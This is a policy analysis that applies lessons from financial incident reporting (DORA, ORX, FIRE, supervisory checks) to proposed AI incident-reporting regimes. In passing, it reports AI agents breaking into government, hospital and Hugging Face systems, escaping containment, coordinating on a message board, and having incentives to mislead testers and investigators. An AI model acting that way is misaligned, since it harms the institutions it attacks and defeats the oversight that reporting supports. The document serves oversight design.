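Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, including serious system failures as well as attacks. The firm must first decide whether an incident is "major", using criteria such as the number of clients affected, how long the disruption lasts and what it costs.

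| Report | Deadline under DORA |
|---|---|
| Initial notice | Four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notice, even if nothing has changed |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report |

The initial notice gives the dates of detection and classification, and the intermediate report adds the date of occurrence. The authority also knows when the notice arrived, so it has all four dates. A firm that later decides an incident was not major can reclassify it but must explain why.

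With only the four-hour limit on the first notice, a firm could put off its decision for weeks and still be on time. The 24-hour limit discourages this, but a firm that first judges an incident to be minor and changes its mind on the tenth day still has four hours from that point. This is fair to a firm that has learned something new, but a supervisor may find it hard to tell such a firm from one that was stalling.

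DORA does not apply to AI developers in general, but its timetable is a useful comparison. If OpenAI became aware of the Medicare breach on 12 August and classified it as major straight away, DORA would have required a first notice by 13 August, an intermediate report by 16 August and a final report by 16 September. OpenAI's first email arrived on 10 September, six days before the investigation would have had to be complete.

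Before DORA, European Banking Authority guidelines also required payment firms to send initial, intermediate and final reports. When the Authority revised the guidelines in 2021, it gave firms 20 working days instead of two weeks to send the final report after business returned to normal. It kept the four-hour limit for the first notice but started it at classification instead of detection, and gave firms up to 24 hours to classify. Regulators had evidently asked for some information before firms could reasonably have it.

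This experience does not show that early notices are accurate, or that they lead authorities to act sooner. Writing them also takes time away from the response, because the engineers who know most about an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it. A company that expects penalties for mistakes may keep its first notice vague. And if an authority counts initial notices as confirmed incidents, false alarms will inflate its totals.

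Authorities can reduce these problems by asking at first only for what happened, who may be affected, what those people should do now and whom they should call. Authorities can also keep unconfirmed notices in a separate column. A four-hour limit may still be too strict for AI incidents, since it can take days to find out whether an agent acted by itself. But a developer usually doesn't need to know why its agent broke into a government website before warning the government.

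### Estimating the reports that have not arrived

Even with good deadlines, a recent month's total will be too low, because some reports will not have arrived yet. If the delays follow a regular pattern, an authority can correct the total. Epidemiologists make similar corrections to recent counts of infections, and insurers estimate claims that customers have yet to make.

The authority starts with older months, for which nearly all the reports have arrived. Suppose it eventually learned of 50 incidents that happened in January, and had received reports of 20 of them within a month of the event. The share reported within a month was 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. If other months look similar, the authority can use the same share for the latest one:

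estimated incidents = reports received ÷ share normally reported by now

If companies report 40 percent of incidents within a month, 12 reports give an estimate of 12 ÷ 0.40, or 30 incidents. But if the latest month was a crisis and companies were so busy containing incidents that they reported only 25 percent within a month, the estimate should be 12 ÷ 0.25, or 48 incidents.

| Share reported within a month | Incidents implied by 12 reports |
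|---|---|
| 60% | 20 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 25% | 48 |

An authority that kept using 40 percent would miss 18 of the 48 incidents. It might also think incidents were falling. If 48 incidents had also happened the month before, with normal reporting, it would have received about 19 reports by the same stage. The drop from 19 to 12 would be due entirely to slower reporting.

The share reported within a month can also rise after a widely publicised incident, because companies may search their logs and report faster than usual. If it rises to 60 percent, the true figure is 20, and the usual correction would overstate it by half.

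Chance also makes the estimate uncertain when there are so few reports. Even if each incident has a 40 percent probability of being reported within a month, 12 reports are reasonably consistent with anything from about 19 to 47 incidents. An authority should publish the number of reports it has received and a range for the total number of incidents, and revise both as late reports come in.

The harder problem is that during a crisis the authority won't know how far the share has fallen until the late reports arrive. It can get an early indication from the dates in the reports it already has. If companies are taking three weeks instead of one to report an incident after detecting it, the share has probably dropped. Drills would also give the authority some idea of how much companies slow down under pressure.

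For AI incidents, the share may never be very stable, because companies often find old incidents in batches when they search millions of transcripts at once. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and OpenAI found the June breach of the Medicare portal in a retrospective review. A single search could add several incidents to months that the authority had considered complete. The correction also covers only incidents that someone eventually reports, so the estimate leaves out those that companies never detect or never disclose.

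## What has worked when financial firms pooled data with one another?

Banks that pool records of their losses also have to allow for late reports, because a bank can take years to discover a loss and enter it in its accounts. Their experience is a closer parallel to AI incident reporting than BCBS 239, which covers data inside one banking group. Several schemes in finance combine or compare data from separate firms:

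| Scheme | What it brings together | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| Basel loss records | Each bank's operational losses over ten years, in common categories | No, for larger banks |
| ORX | Anonymised records of losses from many banks | Yes |
| FIRE | Incident reports that financial firms send to different authorities | Authorities choose whether to use it |
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Records about the same company | Depends on who asks for the data |
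| Supervisory returns | Banks' regular figures, with automatic checks | No |

### Seven types of loss

Operational risk is the risk of losing money because people, processes or computer systems fail, or because of an outside event such as a flood. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* divides these losses into seven types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader deliberately hides a trade |
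| External fraud | A hacker or robber steals money |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells customers unsuitable investments |
| Damage to physical assets | A storm destroys a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software failure stops payments |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount |

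Larger banks must keep ten years of records on losses of at least €20,000 each. For each event, they record when it happened, when they discovered it, when the loss reached their accounts, what caused it and any money they recovered. Someone independent must review the records. A bank can use its own categories from day to day, but its supervisor may ask it to reclassify past losses into the seven types, using written criteria.

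Under the Basel formula, a bank with high past losses for its size must hold more capital, so it has a reason to leave losses out of its records. National supervisors may remove past losses from the formula, and the EU has done so. The EU still requires banks above a certain size to record their losses, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025).

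### How banks exchange losses through ORX

A single bank suffers too few large losses to learn much from its own records. If a certain kind of fraud hits the average bank once in 50 years, one bank's data from the past ten years probably contain no cases. The pooled data of 79 similar banks over the same period would contain about 16 (79 × 10 ÷ 50).

Banks founded ORX, a non-profit association owned by its members, in 2002 to share data on operational losses. After five years it had 36 members and 63,554 loss events, according to Risk.net's *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on data from 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, with total losses of €674 billion.

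ORX membership is voluntary, but only members can use the global exchange. According to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, they receive benchmarks and a line of data for each event, which they can download and analyse. A bank might use the data to decide how much insurance to buy or to check whether its estimate of a worst-case fraud is realistic.

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards (ORRS)* (Laycock, 2011) sets out the rules of the exchange as they stood after its first decade. Members sent their whole loss history every quarter and could correct old records each time. Banks could use their own definitions of losses internally, as long as they converted their data to ORX's definitions before submitting it. ORX has since revised the rules, but members still submit data quarterly.

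Laycock also gave a rule that losses with the same underlying cause count as one event, which the bank classifies by the "root event" that set off the rest. If one wrong price in a database leads to 500 mispriced trades, the bank reports a single event. By this rule, the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted would probably count as one incident.

For losses of €10 million or more, members had to add details such as the bank's role, the type of claimant and up to three "alleged causes". Laycock acknowledged that the cause might be a matter of opinion, whereas the other details were facts.

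ORX ran a set of tests on each submission. If a record looked wrong, the accounting firm PwC contacted the bank that had sent it and passed the answer back to ORX. This apparently let ORX question a record without learning whose it was. A working group then decided whether the data was good enough to publish. Members also had to get an independent review of their data every year.

Two other rules helped to hide banks' identities. Members reported the country of each loss, but ORX told the other members only the region. A new member's past losses entered the database only when at least four banks were adding old data at the same time. If 3,000 old losses had appeared just after one bank joined, the other members would have known whose they were.

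Disguising a firm's identity works less well for very large losses. Many readers would recognise a $5.5 billion loss from March 2021 as Credit Suisse's loss on Archegos. AI developers would be harder to disguise than banks, because only a few companies train frontier models.

ORX has lasted for more than 20 years, probably because banks get something back for their effort. It also helped that regulators had already supplied the categories and that every loss is a sum of money. ORX's growth suggests that banks find the data useful, but does not show that using it reduces their losses.

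### Losses missing from the records

Some losses are missing because they fall below the minimum. Suppose a bank loses €15,000, €25,000, €60,000 and €150,000 in four separate events. With a minimum of €20,000, it records three losses averaging about €78,000. With a minimum of €100,000, which the Basel Committee lets national supervisors choose for some calculations, it records one loss of €150,000. The higher minimum makes the same bank's losses look rarer and larger.

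When firms use different minimums for reporting losses, analysts can solve the problem by applying the highest minimum to everyone. *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) studied losses that 38 large American banking groups had to report to the Federal Reserve. The groups' highest minimum was $20,000, so the researchers discarded every loss below that, which left 299,673 losses.

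Losses that exceed the minimum but never reach the database are harder to correct for. Guillen, Gustafsson and Nielsen treat them as a separate problem in *Combining underreported internal and external data for operational risk measurement*, because the minimum is known but the number of unreported losses is not. ORX's 2011 rules allowed exceptions to full reporting for "legal concerns", so a bank in the middle of a lawsuit might have reported its loss late or not at all.

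Databases compiled from public sources have a much stronger bias. Suppose banks suffer 90 losses of $2 million and ten of $100 million, and newspapers report one in ten of the small losses and all of the large ones. A database built from those reports will contain nine small losses and ten large ones, so large losses will make up more than half of its entries when their true share is 10 percent.

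de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, found a bias of this kind in two commercial databases of losses above $1 million. They assumed that a larger loss was more likely to become public, and estimated how the chance rose with size. Correcting for this significantly reduced the capital that a bank appeared to need. The correction depends on assumptions about losses that nobody outside the bank saw, so it is less reliable than having those losses in the records.

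The two databases agreed closely on American losses as a whole, with a median of $6 million in both, but differed considerably on the largest losses from some event types, such as internal fraud. Because both drew on similar news sources, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues suspected that the companies that compiled them had classified the same kinds of loss differently, despite using an agreed list of categories.

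### Late losses and a growing membership

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 700,000 ORX losses from 74 large banks. The banks took an average of 251 days to discover a loss and another 184 to enter it in their accounts, or 435 in total. The total averaged 199 days for external fraud and 827 for improper business practices, which often lead to long legal disputes.

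The latest figures were therefore too low, and Aldasoro and colleagues left out everything after 2017 even though they had data up to early 2019. The choice of date also affects when losses seem to have peaked, which was 2009 by date of discovery and 2011 by the date they entered the accounts.

According to ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026), significant losses can also keep growing for years after a bank first reports them. This is a good reason to collect the full history each quarter, since the new figures replace the old ones. It is also a reason for caution about ORX's finding that total losses reached a five-year low in 2025, because banks may later raise their figures for that year.

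The number of members has changed too. If 40 banks report 4,000 losses one year and 60 similar banks report 6,000 the next, the total rises by half, but the average stays at 100 losses per bank. Aldasoro and colleagues allowed for this by dividing losses by the participating banks' total income. Unlike dividing by the number of banks, this also adjusts for the size of new members.

### Comparing large banks with small ones

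ORX collects each bank's gross income so that members can compare themselves with banks of a different size. A large bank that loses €30 million on income of €10 billion has lost €0.30 for every €100 of income, while a small bank that loses €6 million on income of €1 billion has lost €0.60. A bank that does not report its American losses must also leave out its American income, or its record will look better than it is.

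Dividing losses by a bank's size assumes that the two rise in proportion. Curti and colleagues found that losses rose somewhat faster than assets among large American banks. A bank with 1 percent more assets had about 1.2 percent higher losses. Most of the difference came from failures in duties to clients, faulty products and improper business practices.

The difference matters more when the banks are far apart in size. If one bank has ten times the assets of another, the Curti result implies that its losses will be about 16 times as high (10^1.2). Suppose the larger bank loses €160 million. Scaling in proportion to assets would give an estimate of €16 million for the smaller bank, but scaling by the Curti result would give about €10 million. The Curti result is an average for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, and a small bank could be quite different.

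Data on how often losses happen may also be harder to apply from one bank to another than data on how large they are. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* shows that the frequency of losses varied by region, while the distribution of their sizes was more consistent.

### Risks that fall under several categories

The seven Basel types make it hard to see some newer risks. Suppose a bank's AI agent pays a supplier twice, gives a customer unsuitable investment advice, and transfers money to a fraudster. These losses would probably go under execution, business practices and external fraud respectively, so no single type would include all the bank's losses from AI.

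Cyber losses caused the same difficulty. Aldasoro and colleagues had to estimate these losses from the event types most likely to include them, which produced a range rather than a single total.

ORX has responded by adding flags, extra labels a bank can attach to a loss of any type. A fraud that began with a hacked supplier could have flags for cyber and third parties but would still count only once, as fraud. In its taxonomy of August 2025, the EBA also added flags, along with 26 subcategories, but kept the seven types so that banks can still compare new losses with old ones. In WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*, experts said the flags could help banks track risks such as AI.

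ORX and the EBA still have separate taxonomies. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) maps the two to each other and says that a bank using ORX's categories in full can work out most of the EBA's.

ORX runs a separate exchange for cyber events. Its members record who attacked, how they did it and which controls failed, according to ORX's *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards*. These details would be more useful to an engineer trying to prevent the next attack than the amount of money lost.

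### A shared format in place of a shared rule

A bank that suffers a computer failure in several countries may have to report it to each country's authorities on a different form. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) completed a common form for such reports, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It covers all operational incidents, including cyberattacks.

Regulators had developed their rules separately. In 2017 the FSB counted 56 schemes of cybersecurity regulation and guidance in its 25 member jurisdictions, according to the IIF (2021), a trade association for financial firms. To write a single rule, governments would have had to agree on which incidents are serious and how soon firms must report them. Many would probably have had to change their laws, and the FSB has no power to make them.

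Agreeing on a form was much easier because regulators already asked for similar information, as the FSB had found by 2023. According to the FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), more than 80 percent of the items needed little or moderate work to design. Authorities and firms held several rounds of workshops to settle the others. Under FIRE, each authority decides what firms must report and when.

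| Part of the form | What the firm reports |
|---|---|
| Reporting details | Who is reporting, to which authorities, and whom to contact |
| Incident details | Reference numbers, description, type, dates, how the firm discovered the incident and why it has to report it |
| Impact assessment | Severity, the customers and services affected, and the financial, operational and reputational effects |
| Incident closure | Causes, lessons and repairs |

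The FIRE form has 87 items, of which 39 are optional. An earlier draft had 99, of which 51 were optional, according to the FSB (2024). Both versions therefore have 48 essential items, so the cuts apparently fell on optional ones. Like DORA, FIRE has separate initial, intermediate and final reports.

FIRE lets regulators keep their own categories where they could not agree on shared ones. For example, no existing list of types of financial firm suited everyone, so each report gives the firm's type and names the list it comes from. This makes FIRE easier to adopt, but an analyst who wants to compare insurers in two countries may still need to map one country's list to the other's.

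FIRE also records who has received a report. If a bank reports an incident to authority A on Monday and authority B on Tuesday, the second report shows that A already knows, so A and B can coordinate. If A forwards its report to authority C, the form records that too. AI developers that report to California, New York and the EU have no comparable arrangement.

Authorities can adopt FIRE in full, in part or not at all. To align with it fully, they must include every essential item and add none of their own. The Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), names no authorities that have adopted the format, though some may have. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review firms' and authorities' experience with it. So far, FIRE is better evidence that regulators can agree on a form than that using the form improves their data.

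Even if every authority adopted FIRE, their totals would not be comparable. If country A requires a report after two hours of disruption and country B after eight, a three-hour failure will appear only in A's figures. FIRE includes a field for why the firm had to report. An analyst could use it to remove A's shorter failures before comparing the two countries, but could not add the failures that were never reported to B.

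### One code for each company

Authorities that share reports also need to know when two reports come from the same firm. FIRE supports the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code of 20 letters and numbers that is the same for a given firm in every country. The code includes four characters that identify the organisation that issued it, 12 that identify the firm, and two that help a computer detect typing errors.

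The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) solves the problem of different spellings of a company's name, but an automated format check will not detect that an employee has entered the wrong subsidiary's code.

A matching LEI also shows only that two reports concern the same legal entity. FIRE collects the name of the group's ultimate parent but not the parent's LEI, so two subsidiaries might still spell the name differently. An LEI doesn't show whether two reports describe the same incident either, which is why FIRE has separate incident references.

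The FSB accepted that not every firm or authority would use the LEI. A report may give a national code or plain text instead, which makes it easier to submit but harder to match.

### Automatic checks on banks' returns

Banks must regularly send their supervisors detailed figures, known as supervisory returns. Computers check the figures against validation rules. For example, a rule might require loans to households, companies and governments to add up to total loans. If a bank reports €40 billion, €50 billion and €10 billion but a total of €105 billion, at least one of the four figures is wrong.

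Risk.net's *Nine in 10 EU banks reported flawed prudential data in Q2* found that 101 of 117 institutions, or 86 percent, failed at least one of the ECB's rules in their figures for the end of June. The article attributed this to recent changes to EU reporting requirements, so that quarter was probably worse than usual.

The figure is a poor measure of how many errors the banks made, because it can be high even when errors are rare. Suppose each bank faces 1,000 checks and has an independent 0.2 percent chance of failing each one. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86 percent, even though banks pass 99.8 percent of all checks on average. Real errors tend to come in groups, because one wrong figure can break several rules, but a count of banks with at least one failure would still exaggerate the problem.

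A failed check also doesn't show how much an error matters, since the error could be a misplaced digit in a minor table or a serious mistake in a bank's reported capital. The share of checks that failed and the size of the corrections that followed would be much more informative.

Data can also pass every check and still be wrong. Validation rules mainly catch contradictions, so they may miss a mistake that a bank makes everywhere. For example, Citi's British securities unit used an unauthorised model for some trades, and its figures could have been wrong but consistent with one another.

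The checks are useful because they are quick, cheap to run, the same for every bank and mandatory. But people still have to find out what went wrong. Weeks after the end of the quarter, the ECB was waiting for explanations of the vast majority of the figures it had flagged.

An authority could easily run similar checks on AI incident reports. It could automatically reject a report that gives a detection date earlier than the incident, or that lists 12 affected customers in one field and 2 in another. The checks would not catch a wrong number that a company had entered in both fields.

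## How well do proposed AI reporting regimes meet the problems banks met?

A computer can check an AI incident report for contradictions only if the form has suitable fields. Several groups have proposed what reports should contain, who should file them and what should happen next. Five of their proposals are detailed enough to compare with what banks turned out to need.

### The five proposals

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, designed a form for the OECD that anyone could fill in, including members of the public. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AI Incident Database and three OECD tools, one of them a portal on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others, making 29. Seven are mandatory:

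- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it, such as direct cause or human error
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

Under the OECD's reporting criteria, the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the developer or deployer are optional. This helps people who know only some of the details. But two reports could meet all seven mandatory criteria and still lack the information needed to tell whether they describe the same event. The OECD lets authorities make more criteria mandatory, and they should probably start with these optional ones.

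CSET made its proposal in two papers. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. One government body would set minimum requirements, which other agencies could adapt to their own fields. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. They wanted a common standard partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

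*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists nine components of a mandatory report: the type of event, type of harm, mechanism of harm, severity, technical information, context, people and organisations involved, response, and ethical impact. Severity includes how long the harm lasted, how many people were exposed to it and whether it can be remedied.

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studies incident reporting in nine American industries and identifies seven choices that the designers of any system have to make, but it does not recommend a single system.

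| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
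| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, made seven recommendations in September 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
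4. Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Sidhu and colleagues offer a reporting template and two sets of principles, one for reports and one for monitoring. Reporters should at first have to give only what they can reasonably know, and later updates should be linked to the first report. Reports should also be open about uncertainty, unambiguous and easy for a computer to analyse. Monitoring should be continuous and traceable, and it should protect privacy and preserve evidence of an incident's impact, such as how many people it affected. Companies should calibrate their monitoring to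 balance false alarms against missed incidents.

### What the proposals cover

| Proposal | Shared definitions | Recorded overrides | Lineage | Speed under stress | A body to check and combine reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, with standard lists of harms and severity levels | No | Weak, because key identifiers are optional | No deadlines | Partly: the OECD's monitor could collect reports |
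| CSET | Yes, based on the OECD's | No | Partly: technical documents and context | "Timely" reports | Yes: a central standard and an investigation agency |
| Wei and Heim | A working definition only | No | Partly: common formats between systems | Suggest a quick first report, with details later | Compare several kinds of body |
| GovAI | Wider scope, including near misses and internal use | Possibly, depending on which data companies must keep | Yes: attribution and preserved data | Encourages early reports | Investigators, but no body to produce statistics |
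| Sidhu and colleagues | A common template, but no single definition | Partly: linked updates | Yes: model versions, logs and report numbers | Yes: short first reports and detection targets | Assume one exists |

The five proposals fit together fairly well. A government could take its definitions from the OECD, its template from Sidhu and colleagues, its rules on evidence from GovAI and its investigation agency from CSET.

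Such a combination would still do little about overrides. None of the five explicitly requires a company to keep an incident's old classification after replacing it. Under the template from Sidhu and colleagues, an authority could see that the number of people affected had fallen from twelve in the first report to two in the next, but not changes the company made before the first report. That is when a manager or lawyer may decide that no report is necessary. A field for any earlier classification and the reason for changing it would help with incidents that do get reported.

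For the rest, someone would have to check a random sample of the incidents that companies chose not to report. None of the proposals clearly gives anyone this power. The investigators proposed by CSET and GovAI would look at serious cases, but a case may look minor only because the company graded it that way. After inspections, bank supervisors lowered some of the scores they had given. AI authorities that relied on companies' own accounts could easily be too generous for years.

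The proposals do better on speed. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to set a target for the average time between an incident and its detection, and to respond to missed targets with measures such as an external audit. This would address slow detection, the main cause of delay in the Philadelphia case.

### Who would write a candid report?

Suppose a developer reports that one of its test agents broke into a hospital's network in May. It also reports that an engineer had warned in March that test agents could reach the internet, and that nobody had acted. Other developers could use this information to check their own tests, but the hospital's lawyers could use it to argue that the developer was negligent, and a prosecutor might want to know who had ignored the warning.

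Wei and Heim write that companies and individuals commonly give fear of liability and legal uncertainty as reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents. Physicians may not act as they said they would, but Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them. If an AI developer did this, its own engineers would lose evidence too.

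Governments have several ways to protect those who report incidents. A safe harbour might spare a company certain fines if it reports within a few days and fixes the problem. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. If reports are confidential, the authority knows who sent them but keeps the names from others. FAS, an American science policy group, has proposed a national reporting hub, probably run by NIST, in which only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. If reports are anonymous, even the authority doesn't know who sent them.

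Anonymity suits an employee who fears losing her job better than it suits a company. An investigator cannot easily ask an anonymous reporter for logs, and people in the industry might guess which frontier developer was involved.

The best-known success is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates American airlines, but it had the space agency NASA run the system. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to these protections and partly to the industry's early involvement in its design.

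The American rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Legal protection is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in reporting. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the aviation programmes also depend on labour unions, which AI companies mostly lack.

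In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum said in May 2026 that the exchange had led to concrete improvements, but it has an interest in presenting a voluntary scheme as a success. It also argues that sharing this information should not trigger a duty to report to a government, because companies would then share less.

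### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

A company that had ignored an obvious danger could report the resulting incident promptly and escape a penalty. Its victims might be unable to use the best evidence of what went wrong. Managers who expected this might also spend less on prevention, since a quick report would spare the company a penalty for adding a safeguard too late.

There is evidence that the threat of consequences works. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

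Supporters of safe harbours can answer much of the objection by narrowing the protection. The law could keep the developer's report out of court but let the hospital obtain the original logs and the engineer's email from March. It could exclude deliberate wrongdoing, reckless conduct and false reports. It could also protect a company only from fines, so victims could still claim compensation. GovAI's seventh recommendation, on checking repairs, would stop a company from reporting the same fault every year without fixing it.

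These limits leave a conflict between getting candid reports and giving courts evidence. The most useful part of a report is often the company's analysis of why its safeguards failed, which may not exist anywhere else. The company may write something vague if a court can see it, but if no court can, the hospital's lawyers will have to reconstruct the failure themselves, at considerable expense.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, and suggest that governments may need separate systems for each. One body could collect protected reports for learning, while a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm and keep its power to punish. The two bodies would need a shared incident number to avoid counting an event twice, but a regulator could use that number to find the protected report, so access to the link would need strict rules.

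Near misses deserve the strongest protection because they have no victims who need compensation. For serious harm, a safe harbour should probably cover only fines for what the company voluntarily discloses, and only for a trial period. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, since nobody knows how much more candid AI companies would become. A rise in the number of reports would not prove that they had become more candid, because each report might contain less.

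### Near misses and the people who have to read them

Near misses are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Someone who studies only harmful events may therefore wait years for enough cases to see a pattern.

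A near miss can also show which safeguard worked. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign at an empty junction. The car's fault is the same as if it had hit someone, and only luck prevented harm. If a second system had stopped the car, engineers would learn that it was worth keeping. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report both incidents and near misses. Companies could choose whether to report hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event.

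The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses. It warns that broad mandatory definitions could produce so many reports that authorities overlook the important ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. Its members have a stake in this, because they would have to write the reports, but the concern is reasonable. Sidhu and colleagues, who have no such stake, also note that a wider duty means more work for companies and authorities, especially if people have to review each report.

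The reporting burden depends on what counts as a near miss. Suppose an industry has ten harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, or 3,000 near misses in all. If each report takes half a day to write and an hour to read, companies need about seven full-time staff between them and the authority needs about two. Large AI developers could easily afford that.

Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four incidents. If a company had to report every flagged transcript, one official spending a minute on each would need about 93 years to read them. An AI model could do the first reading, as one did for Anthropic, but an authority would still need people to check its work.

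A duty to report near misses needs a high threshold. A company might have to send an individual report only if an agent got past at least one safeguard and could have caused serious harm, or if luck alone prevented the harm. For routine cases, such as a filter blocking a forbidden command, it could send a quarterly count and keep the records for auditors to sample. This would miss some useful cases, because nobody knows in advance which small failures will matter. An authority could lower the threshold after a year if it had time to read more reports.

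### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Combining AI incident reports is harder than combining a bank's risk data in at least four ways.

Nobody owns or supervises all the organisations involved, so no one can impose a common dictionary on them. Without coordination, reporting requirements can multiply. Wei and Heim report that 22 American federal agencies had created at least 45 for cybersecurity, some of which duplicated one another. Members of the public rarely report problems to governments. In a European poll about faulty products, 81 percent of consumers with a problem had told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and 10 percent a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, the businesses that deploy AI will hold most of their complaints.

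AI incidents also have no common unit. A bank can add a €20 million fraud to a €5 million flood because both losses are in money, but an authority has no such way to add a death to 20 unwanted visa applications. It can count deaths, financial losses and privacy breaches separately, but to combine them into a single total, someone has to judge how much each matters.

AI systems change much faster than loans, so incidents from 2026 may reveal little about the agents of 2029, whereas ten years of data on mortgage defaults can still be useful. AI systems can also interfere with the evidence. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives them incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

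Finally, serious AI incidents are rare and unlike one another. If they occur independently and the underlying risk stays constant at an average of four a year, chance alone will produce seven or more in about one year in nine, and one or none in about one year in eleven. A government that saw the count rise from one to seven might credit or blame a new law even though the underlying risk had not changed. With an average of 400 a year, chance would usually move the count by about 5 percent.

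In other respects AI developers have an easier task than banks did. Few companies train frontier models, so an authority could meet them all together to agree on definitions and have a named contact at each. Their systems are newer and mostly lack the layers of old software that banks acquired through mergers. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a reporting framework now because doing so later would be costly and inefficient, and the banks' experience strongly supports this argument.

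AI agents also work on computers, which can log nearly everything they do. This let Anthropic search its old transcripts for break-ins. A bank has no such record of a trader agreeing to an unusual term by phone, unless someone recorded the call. If reports are machine-readable, a language model can also reclassify old incidents when the categories change. Revising a taxonomy would then take less work, though people would still have to check the model's labels.

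Most of these advantages belong to the frontier developers. A hospital that uses an AI system may have old software, incomplete logs and nobody trained to investigate. BCBS 239 is quite a close comparison for a developer's own incident register, since one board controls the data, but a much weaker one for a national total that includes hospitals, shops and people running open-weight models at home.

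### Investigate a few incidents or count many?

If serious incidents are so rare and so different from one another, governments might do better to investigate a few cases thoroughly instead of compiling statistics. This is a strong objection to aggregation. For example, a table that recorded the Hugging Face attack as "one cyber incident, severe" would have left out what Wijk and colleagues found about the agents' message board.

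Other developers can act on such a finding even if they know of only one case. According to Matias and Zhang, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms after OpenAI's incident became known. Investigation also leads directly to repairs. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen their containment before restarting agents. Developers can do this properly only if they know how the agents got out.

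*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation as "security-critical" sectors. Aviation may be a better model than banking for the most serious cases. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, has no power to regulate airlines. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate because of this independence and because they can take part in investigations and see the evidence. GovAI and CSET both recommend independent investigations, which no bank data standard would provide.

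However, investigations alone can mislead. Suppose investigators find that four-fifths of serious incidents involved agents with access to email. If four-fifths of all agents have such access, agents with email are no more likely to cause a serious incident than agents without it, so the finding is not a reason to restrict email. Checking this requires data on ordinary agents as well as on those that failed.

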